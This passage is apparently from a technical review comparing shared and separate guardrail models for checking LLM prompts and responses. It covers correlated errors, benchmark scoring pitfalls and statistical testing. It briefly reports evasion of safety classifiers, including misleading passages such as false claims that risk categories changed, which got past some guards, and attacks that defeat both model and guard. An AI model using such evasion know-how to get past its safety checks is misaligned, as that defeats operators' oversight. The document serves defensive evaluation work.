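Rao and colleagues repeated the test with two models that refuse more often. WildGuard reduced attack success from 17.4% to 1.1% on Llama 3 8B Instruct, and from 2.3% to 0.7% on a version of Tulu 2 with extra safety training. These final rates are lower than for the original Tulu 2, but WildGuard missed a larger share of the attacks that succeeded without it. It missed about 6% with Llama 3 and 30% with the safety-trained Tulu 2, compared with 3% with the original Tulu 2.

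One explanation is that the same attacks tend to get past both the main model and the guardrail. The extra safety training used data from the same family as WildGuard's, which would make that more likely. Another is that some of the remaining "successes" are GPT-4's mistakes or harmless answers, which a guardrail should not block. Only about 46 attacks succeeded against the safety-trained model, so a few such cases would matter. Either way, multiplying the guardrail's miss rate by the main model's failure rate would underestimate the remaining risk.

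### Using different models for the two checks

If sharing weights makes two checks more likely to miss the same things, using separate models should help, but research on language models in other roles suggests the benefit may be small. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture, and also when they are more accurate. Two good guardrails from different companies may therefore still make the same mistakes fairly often.

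Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether simple claims were true, then compared the models in pairs. With one way of reading the models' internal signals, choosing the two models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the signals, that share rose slightly. Differences in accuracy between models mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

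Under the formula, using a less accurate second model can easily cancel the gain from a lower correlation. If two checks each miss 10% and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, they jointly miss 4.2%. Replacing one of them with a model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26, but if the new model misses 15%, the joint rate is 4.3%.

These correlations are higher than the 0.15 and 0.23 from Hu and colleagues' counts, even though they used the same filter for both checks. This is probably because the filter read a different text in each check, while Gorbett and colleagues' models judged the same claims. The tasks are too different for a firm comparison, but the results suggest that checking a different text may reduce shared errors at least as much as using a different model.

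Two checks may share even fewer misses if they work in different ways. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) examines checks on the actions of AI agents. Two language models each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and 5.2% got past both. When one of those models was paired with a set of fixed rules, 1.3% got past both.

#### A matched pair of guards

HaloGuard uses separate models to check prompts (version 1.0) and responses (version 2.0). The developers built both from one written policy with 46 sections and 2,940 subcategories, so if the guards disagree about an exchange, the operator can compare their verdicts under the same rule. However, if the policy omits a harm, both guards have the same gap. The response guard's main training set also reuses prompts from the first guard's data, so the guards aren't fully independent even though their weights differ.

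The developers needed about 1.26 million prompts for the prompt guard and 585,000 responses for the response guard. The response guard has only 0.8 billion parameters and takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when it monitors 64 answers at once on one H100 processor. An operator could therefore add one like it to an existing prompt check without much more hardware. Maintaining and testing two models is the larger burden, and using one model for both checks avoids it.

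#### A small detector beside a shared guard

An operator could also keep one model for both checks and add a small detector for prompts only. One candidate is Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a detector of attempts to override a system's instructions. Its weights take up less than 1 GB at 16-bit precision, so it adds little to the memory a large shared guard already needs.

Mishra and colleagues tested the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 before any fine-tuning. From the prompt alone, it predicted harmful answers with an AUPRC of 0.302, while WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 did little better than chance. Giving Prompt Guard 2 the answer raised its score only to 0.357, so the model is a poor substitute for a response check. The corpus contains many attempts to override instructions, so it suits this detector better than ordinary traffic would.

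Mishra and colleagues scored each classifier separately, so their results don't show how many harmful exchanges Prompt Guard 2 would catch that a shared guard would miss. Adding Prompt Guard 2 would also add false alarms. Suppose the shared guard's two checks each wrongly flag 2% of harmless exchanges, and Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. If all three make errors independently, adding Prompt Guard 2 would raise the share of harmless exchanges blocked from 3.96% to 4.92%.

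#### Anthropic's classifiers and cascades

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also check both inputs and outputs. According to *HaloGuard 2.0*, Anthropic generated the training data from a written list of restricted and permitted content. The output classifier estimates harm at every token of an answer and stops generation when the estimate crosses a threshold. Training pairs each unfinished answer with the label of the complete one, so the classifier learns to anticipate harm. Hu and colleagues describe the system as a cascade that includes lightweight classifiers.

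Cascades can save computation, but they change how errors combine. Suppose a small classifier screens every text and passes only suspicious ones to a larger model, which makes the final decision. The system blocks a text only if both models flag it. If each model misses 10% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, independent errors would give the system a miss rate of 19% and a false positive rate of 0.04%. If the errors overlapped completely, the rates would be 10% and 2%. Overlap reduces misses in a cascade and increases false positives, the reverse of its effect when either check can block a text alone. An operator who uses a cascade would normally give the small classifier a low threshold for flagging text, so that it misses very little and leaves the larger model to clear the false positives.

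## What can benchmark scores show about a shared model?

Nearly every guardrail model comes with a table of benchmark scores, usually with separate scores for prompts and responses. Comparing the two is an unreliable way to tell whether a shared model does both jobs well, because the scores mostly come from different test sets, with different shares of harmful text and different definitions of harmful. Very few of the tables include the same model trained for only one check for comparison.

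### What the usual test sets label

The table lists the test sets that appear most often in guardrail papers. "Mixed" means that a set contains both harmful and harmless items.

| Test set | Labels | Items and harmful share | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Prompts | 5,083 (2,853 in some comparisons), about 7% | Real users' messages to a public chatbot demo |
| OpenAI Moderation | Prompts | 1,680, mixed | OpenAI's research on moderation |
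| Aegis | Prompts | 359, mixed | NVIDIA's first Aegis dataset, which draws on prompts that Anthropic published |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Prompts | 100, all harmful | Short requests about severe risks |
| HarmBench prompts | Prompts | 239, all harmful | A benchmark for attacks on language models |
| BeaverTails | Responses | 3,021, mixed | Model answers, many to prompts from Anthropic's data |
| SafeRLHF | Responses | 2,000, mixed | Model answers to the same prompts as BeaverTails |
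| HarmBench responses | Responses | 602, mixed | Model answers to HarmBench requests |
| XSTest responses | Responses | 446, 17% | Eight models' answers to prompts that look dangerous or are |
| WildGuardTest | Both | 1,756 prompts, 46%; 1,766 responses, 17% | Synthetic prompts and answers with human labels |
| Aegis 2.0 | Both | Mixed | Prompts with answers mostly from one early open model |

Rao and colleagues report 368 harmful XSTest responses and 78 benign ones, but they also count 178 refusals in nearly the same set. Refusals are almost always harmless, so the harmful and benign counts appear to be reversed. The harmful share given here for XSTest responses is based on the corrected counts.

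Of the sets in the table, only WildGuardTest and Aegis 2.0 label both the prompt and the response of the same exchange. Aegis 2.0 lets the prompt inherit the label of the whole conversation, so its two labels are not fully separate. Only WildGuardTest has separate human judgements of both texts.

### Why prompt F1 and response F1 are not comparable

F1 depends on the base rate as well as on the model. If π is the share of harmful items, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

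F1 = 2πR / (πR + π + (1 − π)F)

Even if a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% on every kind of text, its F1 varies widely.

| Harmful share | A set with about that share | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | ToxicChat | 70 |
| 17% | WildGuardTest responses | 84 |
| 46% | WildGuardTest prompts | 92 |
| 50% | A balanced set | 92 |
| 100% | SimpleSafetyTests | 95 |

On WildGuardTest, this classifier would score eight points higher on prompts than on responses, although it is equally good at both. WildGuard's own F1 scores there are 88.9 on prompts and 75.4 on responses. If its precision and recall on responses are about equal, its false positive rate on them is about 5%. With the same error rates but the prompts' higher share of harmful examples, its F1 would be about 83. More than half of the 13.5-point gap would then come from the difference in the share of harmful examples.

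On a set with only harmful items, false positives are impossible and F1 depends on recall alone. A model that flags everything would score 100 on such a set but about 13 on ToxicChat. F1 also makes low recall look better on these sets. In Rao and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's moderation service scored 63.0 on SimpleSafetyTests, which means it caught 46 of the 100 requests.

#### Averages can reverse the order

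Most papers summarise each side with an average, commonly calculated in one of two ways. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail that writes out its reasoning and compares it with older models on five prompt sets and five response sets. Its averages weight each set by size. The table also gives a plain average of the same scores, in which every set counts equally.

| Model | Prompts, plain | Responses, plain | Prompts, weighted | Responses, weighted |
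|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 84.0 | 81.0 | 77.7 | 78.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 84.4 | 83.1 | 80.8 | 81.2 |
| ConsisGuard 3B | 85.3 | 83.0 | 81.0 | 81.1 |

All three models look better at checking prompts when scores are averaged plainly, but very slightly better at checking responses when the averages are weighted. The main reason for the switch is ToxicChat, which has a low base rate and makes up about 41% of the prompt weight. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF together make up about 64% of the response weight. A reader could therefore use the same verdicts to argue that sharing has hurt either check.

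The weighted averages can still be used to compare models on prompts alone or on responses alone, because the test sets are the same for every model. These differences are small. ConsisGuard's 7-billion-parameter version averages 81.6 on prompts, less than a point above GuardReasoner 8B.

### A comparison that tested only prompts

In June 2026 Artificial Analysis published a comparison of guardrail models on 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. It averaged the three F1 scores with equal weight, so ToxicChat, with 70% of the prompts, accounted for only a third of the headline score. It also reported recall, the share of unsafe content that a model catches, and specificity, the share of safe content that it lets through, so readers can see both kinds of error.

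Artificial Analysis left the response slot empty in any model template that had one. Two of its three datasets have response labels in some version, but it didn't score models against them. The ranking can help an operator choose a model for checking prompts, but it doesn't measure how well the same model checks responses. The measured latency doesn't apply to response checks either, because they usually have to process the answer as well as the prompt.

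Artificial Analysis made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, and several of the models tested were NVIDIA's Nemotron guardrails. It says it did the analysis independently, and it published its prompts and settings, so others can check the work. Other comparisons also have ties to companies whose guardrails they test. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), published by the software company Red Hat in October 2026, compares the Jev models with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety, cost and latency. In any such comparison, an operator with a shared model should look first for separate results on prompts and responses, since one overall score could hide poor performance on either.

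### An independent test of both sides

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested guardrails on both prompts and responses, and no guardrail vendor is among its authors. It used 1,400 prompts, 1,100 of them harmful, and 1,300 prompt-response pairs, 1,000 of them harmful. It reported recall and false positive rates instead of F1, so the share of harmful examples doesn't distort the comparison.

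The pairs match the prompts one to one, except that the team left out hate speech because answers to hateful statements tended to add little new harm. Hate speech was one of the harder categories for most guards, so the table leaves it out of prompt recall too.

| Model | Prompt recall | Response recall | Prompt false positives | Response false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 95.9% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
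| PolyGuard-Qwen | 93.9% | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 94.1% | 91.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard | 93.5% | 91.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 73.2% | 82.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.0% | 92.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first four are shared guardrails, and each does about equally well on prompts and responses. This is some of the best published evidence that a shared model can be good at both checks. The comparison doesn't include a matched pair of separate models, one for prompts and one for responses, so it can't show whether separate models would do better.

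The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, a short instruction to classify each text as harmful or not, which may partly explain its low prompt recall. In a separate trial on the prompts, a longer instruction raised the accuracy of a related model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. Someone comparing shared and separate models could therefore easily blame sharing for errors caused by a badly chosen instruction.

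#### Could a guard pass without reading the answer?

BELLS-O pairs every harmful prompt with a harmful answer and every benign prompt with a benign one. A guard that received the pair and judged only the prompt again could therefore score as well as one that judged the answer. Qwen3Guard's recall is almost identical on prompts and answers. It may well have used the answers, but this test doesn't distinguish that from judging the prompts twice.

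WildGuardTest is much better for testing whether a model uses the response, because many of its harmful prompts have refusals. A response check that judged prompts perfectly and flagged every response to a harmful one would flag 810 exchanges. At most 299 of these have harmful responses, so its F1 on responses could not exceed 54. WildGuard scored 75.4, so it must have used the responses.

The BELLS-O examples are also easier than most, because Waibl and colleagues excluded borderline content and chose clearly harmless requests as the benign examples. The same model with the same settings can score much higher on one test than on another. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard's recall and false positive rate on the BELLS-O responses would give an F1 of about 98, compared with 78.9 on WildGuardTest.

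### When the guardrail and the test follow different policies

Benchmark labels follow a particular policy, so a guardrail trained on a different policy loses points where the two differ. In Rao and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's older moderation service scored 79.0 on OpenAI's own test set, ahead of GPT-4 and WildGuard, but 9.6 on HarmBench prompts. The service labelled toxicity, while many HarmBench prompts ask politely for help with something dangerous.

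OpenAI's newer service shows the same pattern by category in BELLS-O, where it caught 95% of prompts about physical harm but only 38% of those about scams and other manipulation. An operator who wanted to filter violent content might be happy with it, even though its overall recall was 74%.

Models that read their policy at run time have a related problem. Artificial Analysis wrote one broad policy for each of the three such model families and used it unchanged on all three datasets. The policy for gpt-oss-safeguard classifies a request for a steamy scene between consenting adults as safe. If a dataset's annotators labeled that request unsafe, a model that followed the policy correctly would be marked wrong. ShieldGemma was also given a policy that covers more than the four categories its developers advertise.

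In *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead built a test from existing rules. They collected over 150 policy documents from areas such as finance, law and social media, and extracted more than 1,000 safety rules. A weakly safeguarded language model wrote texts that broke each rule, and these were then rewritten into safe texts on the same subject. The test has over 100,000 examples, about half of them unsafe. The table gives F1 scores for three of the 19 guardrails tested.

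| Model | Messaging platforms | EU AI Act | Finance | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 5.3 | 58.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 56.6 | 86.5 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 | 67.9 | 90.4 | 63.8 | 85.0 |

Flagging everything in a balanced set gives an F1 of 67, and several of these scores are lower than that. Much of this is probably due to differences in policy, since a guardrail that wasn't designed to enforce the EU AI Act will naturally miss violations of it. Still, an operator in a regulated industry can't assume that a guardrail with a good average on the usual test sets will also do well on that industry's rules.

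GUARDSET-X does not report separate scores for prompts and responses. Its closest comparison is between conversations and single statements or requests. Of the 14 models that did well enough to compare, 12 had a higher F1 on conversations about code and 13 on conversations about cybersecurity. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the added context, including the system's answers. But the conversations also contain more text from the user, who reveals the harmful aim step by step, so the answers may not be the reason for the higher scores.

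#### Attacks on the guardrail itself

Ordinary scores are also a poor guide to how a guardrail holds up under attack. Kang and colleagues took unsafe texts that five of the better guardrails all caught, then added passages designed to mislead a classifier, such as a false claim that the risk categories had changed. On average, 93% of the altered texts got past Granite Guardian 5B and 20% got past WildGuard, even though Granite Guardian had the higher F1 on ordinary texts in several of the same areas.

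This matters for a shared design because the input to a response check usually includes the user's message. A passage that causes an error in the prompt check is then processed again by the same weights in the response check. The experiment didn't test whether it would cause an error there too, which an operator would want to know before relying on the second check.

### When training and test data share a source

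A guardrail tends to do best on data similar to its training data. Rao and colleagues' results show this clearly for BeaverDam, a response classifier from the BeaverTails team.

| Response test set | BeaverDam | GPT-4 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 89.9 | 86.1 | 84.4 |
| SafeRLHF | 72.1 | 67.9 | 64.2 |
| HarmBench | 58.4 | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 63.4 | 77.3 | 75.4 |

BeaverDam beat GPT-4 on the two sets with related prompts and trailed it by 14 to 28 points on the others. Those two sets dominate a size-weighted average, so the average score of a specialized model like BeaverDam could look like proof that separate response models are better.

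WildGuard also has an advantage on WildGuardTest, which is a held-out part of the synthetic data that Rao and colleagues made for training. When they removed the disguised prompts from the training data, F1 on disguised test prompts fell from 85.5 to 77.1, but the average on public prompt sets fell by only 1.5 points. They also trained on prompts from the Aegis training set, which may help explain why WildGuard scored 89.4 on the Aegis test. Later models that train on WildGuard's data, such as GLiGuard, have the same advantage on WildGuardTest.

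A model can be linked to a benchmark in less obvious ways than shared examples. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful prompts and won by a wide margin. An uncensored Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts. Waibl and colleagues suspected that the small model was detecting the related model's style, so they had a model from outside the test paraphrase those prompts. The small model's recall fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. Since only 380 of the 1,100 harmful prompts changed, recall on those prompts must have dropped by roughly nine points.

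The responses are more suspect because an uncensored Mistral model wrote all of them before they were paraphrased. The small Mistral model still had the highest response recall, 96.1%, but it also flagged 6.9% of benign answers. The researchers found no remaining advantage for Mistral models on the prompts, but they report no such check for the responses.

This kind of bias can easily affect a shared model's prompt and response scores unequally. Prompts can come from real users, but harmful responses nearly always come from a few permissive models, which may also have written the guardrail's training data.

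### Choosing the mode after seeing the score

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* averages the better of Qwen3Guard's strict-mode and loose-mode scores on each benchmark, which adds another distortion. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the table compares that average with the results of using one mode throughout.

| | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Better mode on each benchmark | 90.0 | 83.9 |
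| Strict throughout | 86.2 | 83.6 |
| Loose throughout | 86.3 | 82.4 |
| Best rival in the same comparison | 87.0 (PolyGuard-Qwen) | 79.9 (WildGuard) |

With one mode fixed, Qwen3Guard no longer leads on prompts but still leads on responses. Selecting between modes also makes the prompt score look six points better than the response score, although the difference in strict mode is less than three points.

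A 4-billion-parameter version without the "controversial" label averaged 85.8 on prompts. With the label, the model averaged 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode, but 89.4 with the better mode for each benchmark. On these figures, the gain came from choosing the mode for each benchmark, since the label did not raise average accuracy on prompts in either fixed mode. The label lets an operator adjust how strict the model is, which is useful if they know whether their policy is closer to strict or loose mode.

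Choosing a separate threshold for each test set inflates scores in the same way, and this is harder to spot when a paper reports only the final score. In a fair comparison, researchers would choose every setting using other data and keep it fixed during testing.

### How much of a difference could be chance

WildGuardTest is one of the larger sets with labels for both prompts and responses, yet it has only 299 harmful responses. If a model catches 75% of them, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 299), or 2.5 points. A 95% interval extends about twice that in each direction, so the model's recall on similar responses could plausibly be from 70% to 80%. XSTest has 78 harmful responses, so a recall of 90% there has a 95% margin of error of nearly seven points.

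Many differences reported in guardrail papers are smaller than this. For instance, WildGuard and a response-only model differed by 0.6 points of F1 on WildGuardTest. Repeating the same test reduces only the uncertainty that comes from randomness in the model's output. Waibl and colleagues ran their test five times, but they rightly based the width of their intervals on the number of distinct prompts.

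False positive rates are even harder to estimate precisely. Several guardrails in BELLS-O flagged none of the 300 benign answers, which gives a 95% interval of 0% to 1.3% for their false positive rate. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful and a guardrail catches 90% of those, a false positive rate in that range means its precision could be anywhere from about 6% to 100%.

#### Testing both models on the same items

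Comparing two models on the same items gives a more precise answer. Both models catch some obvious responses and miss some harder ones. These items don't help determine which model is better, so a paired test uses only the items where the verdicts differ.

Let b be the number of harmful responses that only the first model catches, and c the number that only the second catches. McNemar's test, which Waibl and colleagues used, calculates

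(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose a shared model catches 225 of WildGuardTest's 299 harmful responses and a specialist catches 240, a difference of five percentage points. If the two results came from separate samples, the margin of error would be almost seven points, so the difference could easily be chance. In a chi-squared test with one degree of freedom, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time if the models are equally good.

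Suppose both models judged the same responses and disagreed on 25 of them, with the specialist right on 20 and the shared model right on five. The test gives 15² / 25 = 9, which is strong evidence for the specialist. If they had disagreed on 75, with a split of 45 to 30, the result would be 15² / 75 = 3, which is too weak to settle which model is better. The two recall figures are the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from a published table how strong the evidence is.

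In BELLS-O, PolyGuard-Qwen and the small Mistral model both averaged 92.9% recall on prompts, two points behind Qwen3Guard. The paired test found a significant difference from Qwen3Guard for PolyGuard-Qwen but not for the Mistral model. This is probably because the Mistral model disagreed with Qwen3Guard on more prompts, in both directions, which makes the same gap less certain.

Pairing also reduces the number of examples a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recall from 75% to 78%, a team would need about 3,100 harmful responses for each model if it used separate samples. If both models judged the same responses and disagreed on a tenth of them, about 870 would be enough, which is still nearly three times the number of harmful responses in WildGuardTest.

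### A fair test of sharing

The ablation by Rao and colleagues is the nearest thing to a direct test, since it trained joint and single-task models from the same base model and the same collection. It didn't fix the false positive rate, and it didn't run the alternatives as complete systems. A fuller test could go as follows:

1. Train a shared model and two specialists from the same base model. Give each specialist every example that is useful for its task, including new answers to prompts that have none, so that the shared model doesn't win just by having more data.
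2. Train each version several times with different random seeds. Otherwise a lucky training run could look like an effect of sharing.
3. Tune the instructions equally hard for every model.
4. Set the thresholds on separate data so that both designs have the same false positive rate on prompts, and the same one on responses. The two rates can differ, for example 1% for prompts and 0.2% for responses.
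5. Compare recall on prompts and on responses separately, using paired tests.
6. Run both designs around the same main model and count what reaches users.

A team with limited memory might also test two specialists of half the size.

The test set would need several answers to each prompt. Each harmful request should appear with a refusal, a harmful answer, and a refusal that still gives harmful details. Each harmless request should appear with a normal answer and a harmful one, such as the advice to steal a tiger. The team could then give credit only when a model correctly judges both a safe and a harmful answer to the same prompt. A response check that ignored the answer would give both the same label, so it would be right on half of these answers but get no credit.

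Recall on each check isn't enough to compare a shared model with two separate models, because the two designs may differ in how often both checks miss the same harmful answer.

| | Shared model | Two specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt check misses | 100 | 110 |
| Response check misses | 100 | 110 |
| Both miss, so the answer reaches the user | 45 | 30 |

Anyone who looked only at the separate scores would choose the shared model, even though it lets through 50% more harmful answers. The result could also go the other way, so the team has to count the shared misses, using the same kind of offline run that would settle the question for WildGuard.

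The same run should measure how much help users lose to blocking, counting blocked refusals separately from blocked answers to harmless questions. The team would also want the sample to include ordinary traffic labeled by people who know the product's policy, because harmless messages that resemble attacks are much more common in some products than in others.

The results of such a test would apply only to the main model that wrote the answers. Repeating the test with a second main model, preferably one that refuses much more or much less often, would show whether operators must choose again between one guardrail and two whenever they change the main model.
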